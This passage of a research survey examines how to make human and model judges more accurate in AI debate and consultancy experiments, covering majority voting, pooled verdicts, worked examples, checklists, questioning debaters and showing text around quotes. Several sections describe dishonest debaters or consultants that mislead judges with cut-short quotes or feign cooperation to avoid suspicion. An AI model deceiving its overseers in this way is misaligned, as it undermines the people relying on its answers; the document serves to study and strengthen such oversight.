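A model can still help researchers decide what to test on people, as it did when Liu and colleagues screened their manipulated debates. But the team did not show people the debates that had failed to sway any model, so it may have missed some manipulations that work only on people.

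## What helps judges weigh quotes better?

Word limits, swapped answers and strict instructions about unverified quotes each deal with a single bias, but researchers have also tried to improve judges' verdicts as a whole. The largest gains in debates came from pooling the verdicts of several people and from showing a model judge a few finished debates along with the right answers. Letting judges question the debaters did not make them more accurate. The measures aimed most directly at quotes, such as checklists and showing the text around a quote, are mostly untested in debates.

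### Taking a majority vote

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model judge can read the same debate twice and reach different verdicts. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times, across 400 questions, and took the majority verdict. Using three votes raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, which removed 19% of the errors, and adding more votes didn't help further.

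Suppose the judge has a fixed chance p of being right about a particular debate. If three votes are independent, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance of three right votes plus the chance of exactly two.

| Chance that one verdict is right | Chance that a majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 10% | 3% |

Voting therefore makes the judge's usual verdict on a debate more likely, whether that verdict is right or wrong. If a judge accepts a misleading account of a verified quote nine times out of ten, the majority of three votes will almost always be wrong too.

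The reported gain implies that a single verdict was right about 79% of the time. If the judge had had a 79% chance of being right in every debate, a majority vote of three verdicts would have raised its accuracy to about 89%. It reached only 83%, so it must have made many of its mistakes consistently.

In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. With 400 questions, that drop is too small to show harm, but there is also no sign that voting helped. GPT-4-Turbo tended to believe consultants whether or not they were truthful, and voting makes such a judge more consistent but no better at recognizing when a consultant is wrong.

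### Pooling people

Each question in the main human trial had four to eight judgements per format, so Khan and colleagues could calculate afterwards how groups of judges would have done. The best methods weighted each judge's vote by confidence. One version squared the confidences first, so that one judge at 95% outweighed two at 55%. Accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

There were only 47 questions, so that is a gain of three to five correct answers. Still, six people who were each right 88% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would reach about 99% by simple majority, so the human judges came much closer to the ideal than the model did. Weighting by confidence suits people in debates because their confident verdicts were usually right, but it would suit GPT-4-Turbo less well because the model was overconfident.

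The model's pooled votes were also all on one transcript, whereas the pooled human votes often came from people who had read different debates about the same question. If the honest debater missed the decisive quote in one debate, another debate might include it. Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling mainly corrected the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. Having several people judge the same transcript would separate the two effects.

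Pooling also helped people in consultancy, perhaps for a similar reason. The researchers assigned each consultant's answer at random, so a pool could include people who had heard opposite sides of the same question.

### Judges who discuss the case

Unlike pooling, which keeps judges separate, discussion can make their verdicts less consistent. In Ma and colleagues' tests, critics made judges less consistent when the researchers swapped the answers, and had a similar effect when the researchers padded one answer. GPT-4o-mini kept 72% of its verdicts despite the padding when it judged alone, but only 60% after three rounds of argument with a copy of itself.

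In their other method, a "meta-judge" decides after several models have judged separately. Its consistency was mostly within about two percentage points of a single judge's. The model altered to have no position bias had helped as a critic but made little difference as one of these judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the meta-judge, consistency was 82% with or without it. The researchers suggest that the meta-judge did not identify this model's verdicts as deserving more weight.

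Judges in a pool should probably not see one another's votes either, because a judge who follows the majority adds little to the vote. When Ma and colleagues told single judges that most people preferred one of the answers, 22% to 27% of verdicts on one dataset changed, though some would have changed anyway through random variation.

### Worked examples and training

A few worked examples improved GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points. Khan and colleagues took human debates from the New York study, removed the judge's comments, and put the debates at the start of the prompt, each followed by the letter of the right answer. Half of the right answers were A and half were B. Two to four examples worked best. More did not help further and sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse with any number of examples.

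The examples didn't explain why an answer was right, so it is unclear what GPT-4-Turbo learned from them. It may have learned to recognise a well-supported case, or become less inclined to favour one answer letter. Using up to four debates that people had misjudged worked no better than using ordinary ones, and using more than four made GPT-4-Turbo less accurate. The researchers had expected the misjudged debates to be more instructive.

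Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from the same collection. Training it to give only the letter of the correct answer raised its accuracy to about the level of Claude 2.1. Training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning lowered its accuracy. They think that copying human reasoning kept the model from learning to deliberate for itself. Another possibility is that the judges' comments left out much of what persuaded them.

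Both methods need debates with known answers, but the purpose of debate is to supervise answers that nobody can check. Developers would have to train the judge on questions people can already answer and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones. Michael and colleagues suggest that a model judge could instead learn to predict human verdicts, while people continue to judge debates in new subjects. They also warn that a model trained on Project Gutenberg may remember the stories. Such a judge could score well on this task without learning how to weigh quotes.

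### Instructions and checklists

Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias in five models from 2024 and 2025, and found that the best choice depended on both the model and the task. In one method that combined several measures, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, explained its thinking step by step, and then repeated the task with the answers swapped. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie. On ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers, this method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%. Agreement rose by 7.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and did not change significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

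The results differed on Soumik's set of tricky pairs. This set is closer to a debate between a right and a wrong answer, although it has no opponents and no quotes. The table shows accuracy with each type of instruction.

| Judge | Plain instructions | Scores on five criteria | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
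| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 66.5% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |

Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice, but only Claude's gain was clearly larger than chance would explain, and reasoning did not help the judges in Kenton and colleagues' debates. The combined method did badly for several models, partly because of its ties.

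In Soumik's tests, step-by-step reasoning also reduced bias toward formatted answers, which debate researchers have hardly studied. Four of the five models strongly preferred an answer in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type, to the same content in plain prose. On Soumik's scale from −1 to 1, reasoning lowered this preference from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. No method reliably reduced verbosity bias across all the models.

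Prompt wording can matter as much as the debate's format. In the code experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with the main prompts but by only 7.3 with simpler ones, with the same pair of models. The researchers also recommend auditing the critic and judge before using them, including whether the judge checks the critic's claims. For hidden-passage debates, a similar audit could check whether the judge compares each quote with the claim it is meant to support.

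A checklist would require that comparison. Liu and colleagues propose asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, but they did not test this. They cite research by Guthrie and colleagues on courtroom judges, who are also prone to intuitive errors, and report that checklists and similar procedures have made decisions more consistent across judges. But a checklist, like voting, could remove random differences between judges and still leave them all with the same mistaken view of a quote.

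The closest thing to a checklist in Soumik's experiments was scoring on five criteria. Used alone, this scoring changed accuracy on the tricky pairs by at most 2 points for four models and lowered Llama's by 8. But the criteria were general, and the models' verdicts did not have to match their scores. A checklist for debates could be more specific and have the judge check who says the quoted words, when they say them, and whether the claim follows from them. A judge who sees only a short quote often cannot tell who is speaking or when, so the checklist might work only if the judge also saw more of the text.

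### Questioning the debaters

Letting judges comment or ask questions during a debate has not clearly improved their accuracy. People in Khan and colleagues' trial were equally accurate whether they commented after each round or only read a finished debate. In debates on 400 questions, every model judge was less accurate when GPT-4-Turbo asked questions during the debate. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect from judges' questions in preliminary tests with code and logic problems, so they left them out of their main experiments.

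Khan and colleagues found the human result surprising. It may be because a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know which missing line to ask for. The debater with the right answer does have the story, and the most common problem in wrong verdicts was that this debater chose quotes poorly. Answering a question also takes up part of a 100-word argument that could have been used for new evidence.

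Michael and colleagues came to the opposite view after a small pilot in which they took part themselves. Without a judge's comments, debaters were often unsure whether they had answered a point, and judges' basic confusions went unresolved. The debates also tended to end too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing the argument already was. The team did not measure how judges' comments affected accuracy. In their format the debaters decided together when to stop, so a judge's feedback could help them decide, which it cannot do in a debate with exactly three rounds.

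The New York judges also developed tactics for getting evidence out of a debater, which they discussed in regular feedback sessions:

- Ask for the text around a quote, using its position number.
- Ask for passages from parts of the story that the consultant has not covered, even at random.
- Describe how the other answer might be true and ask for quotes that disprove it.
- Ask an AI debater for a summary of the whole story, which may give away the right answer.

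Nobody compared judges who used these tactics with judges who did not. Asking for random passages is unlikely to uncover a particular line, since 500 characters are less than 2% of a typical story. Asking for the text around a quote is more promising because a misleading quote often stops just before the words that would undermine it. The last tactic relied on GPT-4's honesty training, so it may not work on a model better at defending a wrong answer.

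Consultants also learned from the same sessions. When a judge asked for evidence for the other answer, a dishonest consultant could say there was none, or seem cooperative to avoid suspicion. Any test of these judging tactics would therefore need consultants who expect them.

### Requiring another round

In the New York debates between people, 6 of the 24 wrong verdicts came after a single round. In another 2, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, so neither debater could answer the judge's new reasoning. Michael and colleagues proposed requiring at least one more round in both situations, or rewarding accuracy more heavily, but tested neither idea.

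Another round could have raised accuracy from 84% to at most about 90%, if it had corrected all eight mistakes. The real gain would probably be smaller because many wrong verdicts had several causes. The published figures do not show how many correct verdicts came after one round. If judges stopped early just as often when they were right, stopping early may not have caused the mistakes. Another round would also give a dishonest debater the chance to change a correct verdict.

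The scoring rule already gave judges a reason to continue. Each extra round deducted 0.05 points, so a judge who put 90% on the right answer would break even by reaching about 93%. The researchers suspect that the time and effort of another round also discouraged judges from continuing. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the number of rounds at three, but they did not compare this with letting judges decide when to stop.

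### Showing more of the text

The New York judges had a side panel that listed the quotes in story order, but the team never ran sessions without it, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Even with the panel, a judge has to notice a gap and then persuade a debater to fill it.

Software could automatically show the sentences before and after each quote, since it already has to find the quote in the story to verify it. No debate experiment appears to have tried this, but a study outside debate suggests it might help. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested model judges that looked for errors in text written by other models. In one example, an assistant told a user that the passages it had found did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found no error in three attempts. When the judge also saw the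 passages, it noticed that one gave a price range.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 50%. On a collection of labelled claims, three judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but having the source affected accuracy far more than the choice of judge did.

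With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges found 98% as many errors as they did with the full text. In a typical New York story, 11% would be about 3,000 characters, roughly three times what the debaters revealed. But Kumar and colleagues used the part of the source closest to the claims being checked, whereas debaters choose passages that favour their side. Relevance also mattered. When the judge saw a plausible but wrong document, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

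Kumar and colleagues also numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. False complaints fell about 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. A debate judge could similarly name the line that supports each reason for a verdict. The gain was modest and came from a task with no opponent, so the method would need testing in debates.

Automatically showing judges the text around each quote would probably have exposed the shortened quotes in the *Muck Man* and *Cool War* consultancies without the judge having to ask. It would not reveal a decisive line in another chapter, which an opponent would still have to find. It would also show judges more of the story, so a fair test would need to give other judges the same amount of extra text from elsewhere.

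A stricter approach is to limit how much a speaker's persuasiveness can affect the judge's decision. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol for a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, a situation much like consultancy. Acceptance depends only on checks the answer has passed, and each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance were at most 20%, for example, a false claim would have at most a 0.8% chance of passing three independent checks. Word-for-word matching reliably shows that a quote exists, but it doesn't limit the chance that the quote fails to support the claim. To limit that chance, a judge would need a separate check of what the quote means.
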